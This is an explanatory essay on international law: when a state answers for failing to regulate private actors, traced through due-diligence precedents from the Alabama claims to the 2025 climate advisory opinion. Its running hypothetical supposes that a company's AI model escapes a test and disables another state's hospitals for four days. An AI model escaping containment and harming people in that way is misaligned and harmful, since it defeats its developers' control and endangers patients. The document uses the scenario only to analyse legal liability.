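# Due diligence and state responsibility for failing to regulate private actors

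## When a private act leads to a breach by the state

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has broken an international obligation and what it must do as a result. These obligations come mostly from treaties and customary international law, the unwritten rules that are binding because states follow them in practice and accept them as law.

These rules are hard to apply to private people and companies, because a state is responsible for its own conduct and not for everything that happens on its territory. An early statement of the problem followed the 1923 killing, on Greek territory, of the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The killings set Italy against Greece, and the League of Nations put the legal questions to a group of jurists. They replied that a state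 is responsible for such a crime only if it "has neglected to take all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to catch and try the criminals. The International Law Commission (2007), the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law, still cites that reply as authority. Lawyers now use the term due diligence for the care a state must take to prevent or stop a harm. A state that takes less care can break international law even though somebody else did the damage.

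In an invented case, Developer D, a private company in State H, builds general-purpose AI models. H requires no licence and carries out no inspections. D publishes a report showing that its model can break into well-defended computer networks. Three months later, the model escapes from a test and shuts down hospital systems in State V for four days, causing losses of 200 million dollars. No official of H ordered the test or took part in it. V wants to know whether H, as well as D, has legally wronged it.

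### The two elements of a wrongful act

The starting point is the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted by the International Law Commission (2001). They are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001, but courts rely on them heavily as a statement of customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attributing conduct to a state means treating it in law as the state's own. Whether the conduct was lawful is a separate question that belongs to the second element, breach.

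A state can be responsible for an omission as much as for an act. In its commentary on the Articles, the International Law Commission observed that claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as those based on positive acts. One of its examples is the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, held Albania responsible for mines in its waters because it knew of them, or must have known, and warned nobody. So H can't defend itself by replying that it did nothing, since the complaint is that it failed to act.

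Under Article 3, H also cannot escape responsibility by showing that it complied with its domestic law. D needed no licence in H, so D may not have broken H's law, but international law may still have required H to have a licensing law. Likewise, if H is a federation that leaves the regulation of computing to its provinces, a province's conduct is still H's conduct. A French-Mexican claims commission held in 1929 that this is so even where the constitution gives the central government no power to make its provinces comply.

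The Articles contain only what lawyers call secondary rules, which define what counts as a breach and what follows from it. The obligations themselves come from primary rules, which set out what states must do. Whether a breach requires intention, carelessness or actual damage depends on the primary rule in question. The Commission gives the example of a treaty under which states promise to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, and the other parties do not have to show that they lost anything. V therefore cannot win by citing the Articles alone and must identify an obligation that H owed it.

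### When a company's conduct is the state's own

V's simplest argument would be that D's conduct counts as H's, which would mean that H itself had shut down V's hospitals.

The law is designed to make this hard to show. In theory, as the International Law Commission noted, a legal system could attribute to a state everything that its nationals, residents and companies do. International law does not go that far, partly to limit responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The general rule attributes to a state only the conduct of its organs (legislature, ministries, courts, police, local councils) and of those who act on their behalf. D is not an organ of H. A few exceptions cover actors that are not organs, but some of these, such as the rule for rebels who go on to form a government, plainly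 do not fit D.

Article 5 covers companies that a state's law has empowered to exercise public authority, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners or an airline with delegated immigration powers. It attributes to the state only what the company does in exercising that authority. A railway company with police powers therefore acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys rolling stock. The Commission called this category narrow because domestic law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and permitting an activity under general regulation is not enough. If H had licensed D, the licence would not have made D's tests acts of H. If H had appointed D to inspect other developers' models, D's inspections would be acts of H, but D's tests of its own products still would not.

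Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state if the person or company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading authority on control is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (Nicaragua v. United States, 1986). The United States had supported the contras, an armed group fighting the Nicaraguan government, and Nicaragua asked the court to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The court refused, but held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support. It found that neither heavy subsidies nor general control over a force that depended heavily on American help was enough to make the contras' abuses American acts. In a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, the court said Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United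 States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the abuses took place.

That is a demanding test, and another court has rejected it. In the Tadić case of 1999, the appeals chamber of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred "overall control", under which a state must help plan and supervise an armed group's operations as well as finance and equip it. The Commission played down the conflict, noting that the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide which rules of war applied, whereas the ICJ was deciding the responsibility of a state. V fails on both tests because H neither planned nor supervised anything, so the choice between them hardly matters for D.

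Ownership would not change this by itself. A state-owned company is a separate legal person, and its conduct is not the state's unless the company exercises public authority or the state uses its ownership to bring about the particular result. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal applied this rule in 1987 to a state oil company that had seized property, where nobody had proved that Iran used its stake to direct the seizure. On these authorities, D's tests would not count as H's conduct even if H held shares in D and paid for its data centres.

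If H's security service tells D to turn the model on V's networks, D's conduct is attributable to H. The answer is less clear if H's defence ministry orders a lawful test on a sealed network and the model escapes. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally assume the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. The test is whether the harmful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the conduct remains attributable to it even if someone ignored particular instructions. The Commission also excluded from attribution conduct that had only a peripheral link to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". It was considering auxiliaries and volunteers, who can choose to disobey. It is unsettled how the distinction applies to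 software that escapes the control of the ministry and the contractor at the same time.

Much of the legal writing on AI and state responsibility concerns this military setting. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state can incur responsibility well before it deploys a system, if it fails to ensure that the AI it develops or buys complies with its international obligations. Boutin also accepts that responsibility may arise in connection with private developers of military AI. That kind of argument would apply fairly easily to the defence ministry's contract, but it would be harder to apply to D's commercial test, which H neither ordered nor paid for.

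The last possibility is that the state adopts private conduct after the event. Under Article 11, the conduct becomes the state's own if, and to the extent that, the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. The state must clearly and unequivocally identify the conduct and make it its own, through words or actions. Approval alone is not enough, because governments often express approval without meaning to take responsibility. If a minister in H praises the skill of D's engineers the morning after the outage, that praise does not make the outage an act of H.

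On the basic facts, D meets none of these tests, and most AI companies would not either. If none of the tests is met, a state is not responsible for the conduct of private parties unless it has specifically undertaken to be, so V needs a different kind of claim.

### The state's own omission

That claim concerns what H's own officials and legislators failed to do, and does not attribute D's conduct to H. A speaker in the International Law Commission (1975) illustrated the difference with the example of an embassy. If a policeman wrongly enters the building, his act is the state's act, but if a private person does so, the state's wrong, if any, is its failure to protect the building or punish the intruder.

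Four years later, the International Court of Justice decided a real case that resembled the example. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), better known as the Tehran Hostages case, both forms of responsibility arose from the same set of facts.

On 4 November 1979 militants attacked the United States embassy in Tehran. They took about three hours to overrun it, during which no police, soldiers or officials intervened, despite repeated calls for help. The militants took the staff hostage. The next day others seized the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz.

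The Court first held that the attack was not an act of Iran. The militants had no official status, and the evidence did not show that any state organ had charged them with the operation. Three days before the attack, Iran's religious leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had publicly urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The judges thought it would go too far to treat this general appeal as authorization to seize a particular embassy, and they noted that the militants claimed the plan as their own. Khomeini's reported congratulations on the evening of the attack did not change its private character either.

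Iran was still responsible for its own inaction. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations places a host government under a "special duty to take all appropriate steps" to protect embassies from intrusion, and Iran took none. The judges found that the Iranian authorities knew their obligations and the urgent need to act, had the means to act, and completely failed to do so. The evidence that they had the means came largely from how Iran handled similar incidents. In February 1979, when attackers seized the same embassy, the government sent a detachment of Revolutionary Guards, who quickly freed the ambassador. On 1 November, police protected the building from a large crowd. On 6 November, two days after the embassy fell, the authorities promptly removed militants who had invaded the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah. The Court concluded that the failure was due to more than negligence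 or a lack of means.

Iranian officials endorsed the embassy occupation from the start, and on 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities complied. The International Court of Justice held that this approval, together with the decision to perpetuate the occupation, had turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of Iran, and the militants into its agents. Until then the charge had been that Iran failed to protect the embassy from intruders. Now Iran was also breaking the rule that a host state's own agents may not enter an embassy without consent, as well as the ban on detaining diplomats. The Court considered these breaches more serious than the original failure to protect. By 12 votes to 3, it decided that Iran owed the United States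 reparation.

H could move from one form of responsibility to the other in the same way. Suppose the model is still running on D's servers on the second day of the outage. D offers to shut it down, but H forbids it and announces that the hospitals will stay offline until V drops a trade complaint. From then on, H is using the outage as an instrument of policy, and V can argue that the continuing disruption has become H's own act.

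The case is a very strong precedent for responsibility by omission, but a weaker guide to how easily V would win. Iran owed a duty to protect named buildings, which treaties set out in detail (the Court added that general international law imposed it too), and its officials ignored people who were asking them for help during the attack. Very few cases of poor regulation share these features. V has no convention on the protection of hospitals from runaway software, and H may say that nobody asked it for help.

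The ICJ applied the same reasoning to regulation in 2025. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) on climate change answers the UN General Assembly's questions about what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. An advisory opinion is not binding, but it carries great authority. Some participants had argued that states cannot be responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emit, because the companies' conduct is not attributable to them. The Court replied in paragraph 428 that the relevant obligations include a duty to regulate private actors as a matter of due diligence. The state's own failure to exercise that diligence is attributed to it, so the question of attributing the companies' conduct "does not arise". A state may be responsible, for example, if it has not taken the legislative and regulatory measures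 needed to limit private emissions under its jurisdiction. The Court cited the Tehran Hostages judgment among its authorities for this.

H can therefore no longer expect to defeat the claim just by pointing out that D is a private company. But paragraph 428 relies on the Court's earlier finding that treaties and custom impose a duty to regulate private emissions. The Court needed that duty before it could say that a failure to regulate was the state's own breach. V would have to find a comparable duty covering D's tests, because paragraph 428 resolves the attribution problem but does not establish such a duty.

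### Conduct, result and two kinds of due diligence

Even if V finds an obligation, whether the state has breached it depends largely on its type. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, and effort alone does not satisfy it. An obligation of conduct requires the state to make an adequate effort, and the state does not breach it merely because the harm happens.

The ICJ reads the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as containing both an obligation of result and an obligation of conduct. Every party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national plan for cutting emissions. This is an obligation of result, so a government that submits no plan is in breach however hard it tried to produce one. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct, which a government can meet by using due diligence and its best efforts, even if it misses its target. The Court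 described the standard of diligence as stringent and warned that the two types of obligation cannot always be strictly separated.

If H had promised V by treaty that no AI system in its territory would disable a hospital abroad, V would need to prove little more than the outage and its source. States rarely make such promises. Their duties to prevent private harm are normally obligations of conduct, so V must also show what H should have done, in the three months after D's report or earlier, but did not do.

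The type of obligation also affects when a breach begins. Under Article 14, a state that must prevent a given event breaches its obligation when the event occurs. Under such a duty, H would not have been in breach during those three months, even if it did nothing, until the hospitals were disrupted. If H had instead agreed to take a specific step, such as setting up an inspectorate by a certain date, it would be in breach the day after the deadline, even if every hospital in V was running normally. The ICJ confirmed in 2025 that responsibility does not in itself require damage. Causation becomes relevant when the injured state asks for reparation.

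Companies also use the phrase due diligence for the checks they make on their suppliers or on a firm they plan to buy, and they answer for those checks under domestic law or their contracts. In the law of state responsibility, due diligence is a standard for governments, and other states can hold them to it. A state can fail to meet its standard even when the company has met its own, and vice versa. D might vet every chip supplier and data vendor it deals with, and H would still be in breach if it owed V some oversight of dangerous tests and provided none. Or D might be reckless and H blameless, if H had a competent inspectorate and D lied to it.

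## Where the duty to prevent harm to other states comes from

V still has to identify an obligation that H owed it, and no treaty between the two covers escaped software. V's best candidate in customary law is the duty of prevention, which requires a state to take appropriate measures to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states.

International lawyers derive the duty from sovereignty, though sovereignty may seem to count against it, since H makes the law on its own territory and V has no say in which companies H licenses there. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, Ridings (2025), who leads the International Law Commission's current work on due diligence, traces the idea through three arbitrations over warships, a small island and smoke. In two of them, the governments had agreed on part of the answer in advance, so V has to work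 out how much of each award came from general law and how much from the parties' agreement.

### The Alabama claims (1872)

Britain declared itself neutral in the American Civil War in May 1861. Agents of the Confederacy, the southern states that had broken away, then ordered warships from private British yards. American diplomats warned the British government about a ship being built in Liverpool for the Confederacy, but the order to detain it came too late. The ship sailed in 1862, took on its weapons near the Azores from two vessels that had also come from Britain, and attacked American merchant shipping as the Alabama.

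The two governments agreed to arbitrate in the *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain* (1871), usually called the Treaty of Washington. Britain expressed regret for the escape of the ships but admitted no liability. Article VI gave the five arbitrators three rules to apply:

1. A neutral government must use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out, arming or equipping a ship that it has "reasonable ground to believe" will make war on a friendly power. It must use the same diligence to stop such a ship from leaving if someone has specially adapted it for war there.
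2. It must not let either side in the war use its ports or waters as a naval base, or to obtain more arms or recruits.
3. It must use due diligence in its ports and waters, and over everyone in its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of these duties.

Britain stated in the same article that it did not accept these rules as the law in force when the ships sailed. It agreed only that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to follow them. According to an account of the negotiations published on Trans-Lex, an online collection of legal texts, the British commissioners had wanted to leave the arbitrator free to decide on the facts, but agreed to this assumption because the Americans would discuss rules for the future only if the same rules applied to the Alabama.

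The treaty did not define due diligence. Lord Cairns complained in the House of Lords that the phrase "by itself means nothing", since conduct that is diligent for one power may not be diligent for a greater one. Each government then offered the arbitrators its own definition.

Britain's standard of due diligence was modest. In a report for an association of international lawyers, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law*, French and Stephens (2014) quote it as "such care as governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", together with the care reasonably expected of them in international matters. The Spectator, summarising the British case in February 1872, took this to mean that a government need not be more zealous on another government's behalf than on its own.

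Britain's lawyers went further in the *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel*, which The London Gazette printed that October. They pointed out that private shipbuilders had built the Alabama in the ordinary course of trade and that the ship had left Britain unarmed. They argued that a neutral state did enough if its laws made such provision as was "ordinarily practicable" and its officials used those laws properly when the need arose. British ministers had only the powers that British law gave them, so nobody could judge their diligence without looking at that law. This argument is serious, since a government that respects the rule of law cannot seize a private shipyard's property simply because a foreign ambassador asks it to.

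The United States replied that domestic law is only the machinery with which a government performs its international duties, and can neither create nor destroy them. If the machinery was inadequate, the government had to improve it. The United States made this argument in its written case, which the State Department's Office of the Historian publishes as *The duties which Great Britain, as a Neutral, should have observed*. It said it had improved its own laws, passing a neutrality law in 1794 after British complaints and further laws in 1817 and 1818, when Portugal was complaining about privateers from Baltimore. It also reminded the arbitrators that it had repeatedly asked Britain to strengthen its 1819 statute, which Parliament did in 1870.

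The American record was less helpful than this suggests. When Portugal asked for compensation for ships that the privateers had captured, the United States refused, saying it had stopped every violation brought before its courts with evidence. Britain was now making a similar argument. Before the arbitrators, however, the United States called for diligence in proportion to the importance of the matter and the strength of the state concerned, including "active vigilance" to discover hostile plans.

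The arbitrators largely sided with the United States. Their award, as printed in The London Gazette in September 1872, required neutral governments to use diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure would create for either side in the war. Under this test, the danger to the other state determines how much care a government must take, whatever it normally does at home. The award did not repeat the American reference to the strength of the state. The arbitrators also rejected Britain's defence that its officials lacked the legal powers to act.

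All five arbitrators found that Britain had failed in its duty over the Alabama, although the British member, Sir Alexander Cockburn, gave separate reasons. They reached the same conclusion about the Florida, another ship from Liverpool, by four votes to one. A British colonial court in Nassau had acquitted the Florida, but the arbitrators held that this did not relieve Britain of responsibility.

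The award held Britain responsible for only some of the Confederate ships. The Shenandoah had left London as a merchant vessel, the Sea King, and became a warship only near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found no lack of diligence up to then. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible for what the ship did after a later stop in Melbourne, where it secretly recruited men. They cleared Britain completely over six other cruisers. So damage done by a ship from a state's ports did not by itself mean that the state had failed to take proper care.

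The award is poor evidence that neutral states already owed the duties in the treaty's three rules in 1862, because Britain accepted those rules only for the purposes of the treaty. Cockburn disliked the limits the rules placed on the arbitrators, as Moore reports in *Alabama Claims Arbitration 1872*, in an otherwise scathing account of his dissent. A later work, *Responsibility of states for damage caused in their territory*, objects that the award applied no principles of international law, which is fair as far as the three rules are concerned. But the rules left open how much diligence was due and whether a gap in domestic law was an excuse. The arbitrators had to answer both questions themselves, and their answers are the useful part of the precedent. French and Stephens value the case for this reason, as an early decision that measured a state's control of private acts by an international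 standard.

Suppose that V's ambassador reads D's report and asks H to make D isolate its tests from the internet. H's minister replies, truthfully, that no statute allows the government to order this. If H owed V a duty of diligence, H could not rely on that reply under the Alabama award, and the ambassador's warning would weaken H's position. H could still argue that the facts differ, because Confederate agents ordered the Alabama for use against the United States, whereas nobody at D meant to hurt V, and the rules of 1871 concerned ships intended for war.

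### Island of Palmas (1928)

The second dispute was over who owned Palmas, a small inhabited island between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. The United States claimed the island through Spain, which had ceded the Philippines to it in 1898. It argued that Spain had discovered Palmas centuries earlier and that the island belonged geographically to the Philippines. The Netherlands based its claim on the authority that it, and the Dutch East India Company before it, had exercised over the island for some two centuries, largely through agreements with local rulers.

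The sole arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, had to decide whether a state that had discovered a territory but never governed it could have a better claim than a state that governed it without having discovered it. He considered what sovereignty over territory is for. A sovereign state has the right to exclude other states from acting on its territory. Since those states cannot go in to protect themselves or their citizens, the sovereign has to protect their rights there. Ridings summarises the duty as protecting the rights of other states, especially their inviolability and the rights they may claim for their nationals in that territory.

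A state that discovers an island and then leaves it alone cannot protect anyone's rights there. Huber therefore held that an old discovery could not prevail over a long and peaceful exercise of authority, and he awarded Palmas to the Netherlands.

The case is weak authority for V's claim. Huber used the duty to explain why a title to territory requires real government, and he did not have to decide what happens when a state neglects it. He also spoke of protecting other states' rights within the territory, while V's hospitals are outside H. But the reason he gave applies well to V. If V sent its own engineers or police into D's data centre to shut down the model, it would violate H's sovereignty. Only H can lawfully force its way in, so if H keeps V out and declines to act itself, V has no lawful way to stop the danger at its source.

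### Trail Smelter (1938 and 1941)

The third case applied the idea to ordinary industry in peacetime. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran a large lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States border. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two 409-foot chimneys and increased production. Monthly sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

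A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was causing damage and paid some farmers. In 1928 the residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its directors' consent, and the individual settlements stopped. By then the American government had taken up the matter. A joint US-Canadian commission assessed the damage in 1931 and recommended equipment to capture sulphur. The company installed some, but in 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing.

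#### What the parties had already agreed

The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reprints the special agreement that sent the dispute to arbitration and the tribunal's decisions. Under the 1935 agreement, Canada promised to pay a fixed sum for all damage before 1932. The tribunal had to decide (1) whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington State since the start of 1932, and what compensation was due; (2) whether the smelter should have to refrain from causing damage in future; (3) what measures it should adopt; and (4) what should be paid as a result of the answers to (2) and (3).

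None of these questions was about whether Canada was legally responsible for a private company's fumes. The tribunal noted in its first decision, in 1938, that Canada "has assumed by the Convention an international responsibility". The Convention also required the tribunal to apply American law and practice on similar questions as well as international law, and to consider both governments' wish for a just solution.

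Canada and the United States disagreed about how much harm the smelter had to prevent. Canada wanted to use the joint commission's definition of damage, which left out occasional harm from air pockets or unusual weather. The United States maintained that it had grounds for complaint whenever fumes were frequent, prolonged or intense enough to cause injury, whatever equipment the company had installed.

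#### The principle and its limits

In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal began with a textbook statement that a state must protect other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. It found the same principle in international decisions from the Alabama case onward and noted that Canada did not question it. The difficulty was deciding which acts counted as injurious.

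The tribunal knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, so it turned to disputes between members of federations. A Swiss court had allowed a canton to reopen a shooting range near its neighbour's border after improvements, because demanding absolute safety would be too much. The US Supreme Court had refused to stop Illinois from polluting a river with sewage, partly because Missouri, the complainant, did the same. It had also refused New York an order against New Jersey's sewage plans because the experts disagreed about the harm. But it had ruled for Georgia against Tennessee copper smelters whose fumes were damaging forests and crops across the state line.

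The tribunal concluded from these cases that a state may not "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory, or to people or property there. The words "or permit" extend the principle to harm caused by private companies. The principle applies only when the case is of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

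Both limits came from the Supreme Court, which had used them as reasons for caution when one state asked it to take the drastic step of controlling another's conduct. The tribunal thought the same caution suited its own unusual powers, but it wrote the limits into its statement of what states may do. This left some doubt about whether a state that causes minor or poorly documented harm has acted lawfully, or whether a tribunal should simply not order it to stop.

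V has a reasonable chance of satisfying both limits. Hospitals losing their systems for four days would probably count as a serious consequence by any standard. The evidence could be harder to provide, because V must trace the intrusion to D's model and the best records may be on D's servers.

#### The regime

The tribunal had been ready to give a final decision in 1938 but considered the data inadequate. It instead ordered a trial period under two scientists whom the governments had originally chosen to assist it. They studied the valley's air with balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders, and produced a 374-page report. They found that fumes often collected overnight and sank to the ground at around nine or ten in the morning, a pattern that a limit on total emissions would not have addressed.

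The permanent regime of 1941 set hourly limits on sulphur that ranged from nothing to 11 tons, depending on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. If a recorder six miles below the smelter showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour. If the air was also still, it had to stop emissions completely until the readings fell.

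The smelter had to keep records and send monthly summaries to both governments, whose investigators could inspect the plant. It also had to emit less than the hourly limits allowed if prudent operation required it. From the end of 1942, either government could request changes to these rules, and if the other refused, a panel of scientists would decide.

The tribunal wanted to stop the damage and keep the plant running. It rejected an American proposal for automatic payments whenever readings passed a set level, because this would unduly hamper the smelter. But it provided for compensation if the regime failed to prevent damage, even when the smelter had followed every instruction. Canada could therefore have faced a claim despite proof of careful operation, which is hard to reconcile with Stephens's view, quoted by French and Stephens, that the case applied a standard of due diligence.

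A tribunal in V's case could draw on this design by requiring D to isolate its tests, keep logs, stop when an alarm detects unexpected outside connections and admit inspectors from both states. But the Trail tribunal could impose its regime only because Canada had consented, and V would need H's consent to give any tribunal a similar power.

#### How strong a precedent?

The Trail Smelter case is weaker authority for this duty than its fame suggests. Canada had accepted responsibility by treaty before the arbitrators met. They took their rule largely from United States domestic cases, as the treaty allowed, but those cases concerned American states, which, unlike sovereign states, had accepted a common constitution and supreme court. The tribunal called these rulings "decisions in equity", meaning that they rested partly on fairness. It also confined its principle to fumes and tied its solution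 to conditions at the time in a single river valley.

Still, the agreement does not explain the whole award. The tribunal held that Canada was "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", and added that Canada had a duty to make that conduct lawful "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". Read literally, the first statement seems to attribute a private company's conduct to the state, which modern law would not accept on these facts. The second describes the government's duty to control the company and is the better basis for V's argument. The tribunal also explained that it was reasonable to follow American cases by analogy where international law had no contrary rule. Canada's failure to contest the general principle also helps, although a government that has already agreed to pay has little reason to argue about legal theory.

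Trail Smelter alone probably does not prove that a customary duty existed in 1941. Its authority comes mostly from what states and courts did later.

### Stockholm Principle 21 and the 1996 opinion

The ICJ stated a related duty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, and states generalised the idea at the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration gives states the sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies. It also makes them responsible for ensuring that "activities within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas outside any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

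Principle 21 is much broader than the Trail award. It covers environmental damage of every kind and does not mention serious consequences or clear evidence. It also covers activities outside a state's territory that are under the state's jurisdiction or control, such as those on its ships. But the declaration was not a treaty, so its adoption by governments did not by itself make Principle 21 binding.

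In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that international law now places a general obligation on every state to make sure that what happens under its jurisdiction and control respects the environment of other countries and of areas beyond national control. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments argued that environmental law prohibited both, citing Principle 21 among other texts, while others replied that the environmental treaties mainly concerned peacetime. The Court did not accept that these treaties took away a state's right to defend itself, but it held that a state must consider environmental damage when judging whether force is necessary and proportionate.

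The Court stated the general obligation in one sentence, without reviewing the state practice behind it. Lawyers nevertheless treat the passage as confirming that the core of Principle 21 is customary law, which greatly helps a state with no treaty to rely on. If D's data centre had poisoned a river that flows into V, V could invoke that obligation directly. But a hospital's computer network is not obviously part of the environment, so for the outage V needs a duty that also covers other kinds of harm.

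## Is there one general duty or several separate ones?

No court has yet applied a duty of prevention to AI. If that duty exists only for the environment and a few other fields, V's claim over the hospitals probably fails regardless of how careful H was. If it covers every kind of activity, V can rely on it without a new treaty. Lawyers have argued about the duty's scope for roughly a decade, mostly in connection with cyberattacks, without settling it.

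### Three ideas with overlapping names

Part of the disagreement is about words. Ridings (2025) observed that governments arguing the climate case before the ICJ used "prevention principle", "no-harm principle" and "duty of due diligence" inconsistently and with overlapping meanings. Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, offered the Commission a way to separate these terms in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026).

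In Oyarzábal's scheme, the no-harm rule is the broad foundation and forbids a state from allowing harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control. The duty of prevention develops that rule in environmental law, where it applies to risks of significant harm and requires the state to assess environmental impact. Due diligence is the standard for judging whether a state has complied with the duty of prevention.

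Suppose H had written to D once a year asking it to be careful. V would invoke the no-harm rule to show that H could not ignore dangers to other states, and the duty of prevention to show that H had to act before the model escaped. V would use the standard of due diligence to show that a yearly letter was not enough.

The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, followed much the same pattern in a resolution on the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction. Article 2 requires states to prevent harm to that environment, and Article 3 requires them to exercise due diligence in doing so.

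If due diligence is only a standard, V must show both that H was careless and that an underlying rule required H to take care. Ridings, however, has not accepted that it is only a standard. She finds that some states treat due diligence as an obligation in its own right, which she calls its original form. In a lecture, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026), she described how scholars had moved away from seeing it as an obligation over several decades. Governments have recently revived that view in statements on cyberspace.

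### The argument for a general duty

The argument has four steps:

1. A state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.
2. This rule covers every kind of activity, unless states have agreed on an exception or a more specific rule.
3. Harm from an AI system can be contrary to another state's rights.
4. A state that hosts AI developers must therefore take reasonable care to prevent or stop such harm.

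The rule about territory comes from a sentence in the ICJ's Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* by Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) is the best source for the claim that the rule covers every activity. The paper is about harmful cyber operations, so V depends on extending its argument to AI, but the extension is small when an AI system has broken into a hospital's network.

Coco and de Souza Dias describe a "patchwork" of duties that all require reasonable care, rather than a single duty called due diligence. Two of these, the Corfu Channel rule and a no-harm rule, belong to general international law. Their no-harm rule requires states to prevent and remedy significant transboundary harm, even from lawful activities, so it includes much of what Oyarzábal calls prevention. The other duties come from human rights law and the law of armed conflict.

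Coco and de Souza Dias mainly argue that a rule of general international law applies to new technology by default, so a government that wants an exemption for computer networks has to show that states agreed to one. They found no such agreement, but they did find many governments and international bodies affirming that international law as a whole applies in cyberspace.

If this is right, H gains nothing by pointing out that no rule mentions AI. But each step of the argument has critics. McDonald (2019) argues that due diligence exists only within particular rules, so a lawyer must always start with the rule and then ask how much care it requires. *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, develops the same criticism and applies it to AI. Both sides of the debate have some connection to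 governments. Japan funded the research by Coco and de Souza Dias, and McDonald was an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office.

### One sentence from 1949

The ICJ based Albania's duty to warn ships about the mines on three principles: considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and an obligation on every state not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". McDonald points out that the court did not derive the duty from due diligence.

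This is correct, but it weakens the argument less than it might seem to. The third principle is itself an obligation, and the Court imposed it on every state. Coco and de Souza Dias agree with McDonald that due diligence is a standard attached to other rules. They disagree with him about whether this obligation extends beyond the facts of the 1949 case.

The EJIL: Talk! post reads the sentence narrowly because the case was about innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to sail through a state's coastal waters, and the Court mentioned the wider principle only once, without developing it. The post concedes that nothing in the sentence limits the principle to the sea. The Court's reasoning also favours V. The treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the judges filled the gap with general principles, and V has a similar gap to fill.

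McDonald also quotes the legal scholar Sarah Heathcote, who reads the case as requiring diligence only where another state has an established right, such as innocent passage, and not just an interest. Her example is a government that fails to prevent a banking collapse, which then sets off a global financial crisis. Other states suffer badly, but they have no legal right to sound banks abroad.

The critics' best point is that a duty "not to allow knowingly" applies only to known dangers, so it is narrower than a duty to prevent dangers from arising. The EJIL: Talk! post argues that anyone who claims the wider duty exists must prove it from state practice. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 academic study initiated by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, supports a general rule of due diligence. But according to the post, even the Manual requires states only to end harmful operations, not to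 take preventive steps. Coco and de Souza Dias think the obligation covers both.

For V, the choice of reading determines whether H could be in breach for the three months after D's report or only for the four days of the outage. On the narrow reading, H did nothing wrong by leaving D unlicensed and uninspected, but it would break the rule if V telephoned on the first morning of the outage and H did nothing even though it could have the model shut down.

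### Whether the rule covers every subject

McDonald relies most on the ICJ's 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre. Serbia had a treaty duty to prevent genocide. The Court noted that other treaties contain duties to prevent, but said their content varies with the treaty's wording and the acts to be prevented. It added that it did not "purport to establish a general jurisprudence" for all of them.

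The judges warned against copying the content of one duty into another, but they did not decide whether a basic duty underlies the specific ones. McDonald's conclusion that there is no general principle therefore goes further than the passage supports. The warning is still a good reason not to apply the detailed environmental rules on impact assessment unchanged to AI laboratories.

The 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, between Argentina and Uruguay, can also be read either way. The Court traced the customary principle of prevention to the diligence a state owes within its own territory. McDonald treats the case as an example of the Court looking for diligence inside environmental rules, and the Court did do that. But if the environmental rule grew out of an older territorial duty, that duty was presumably not limited to the environment.

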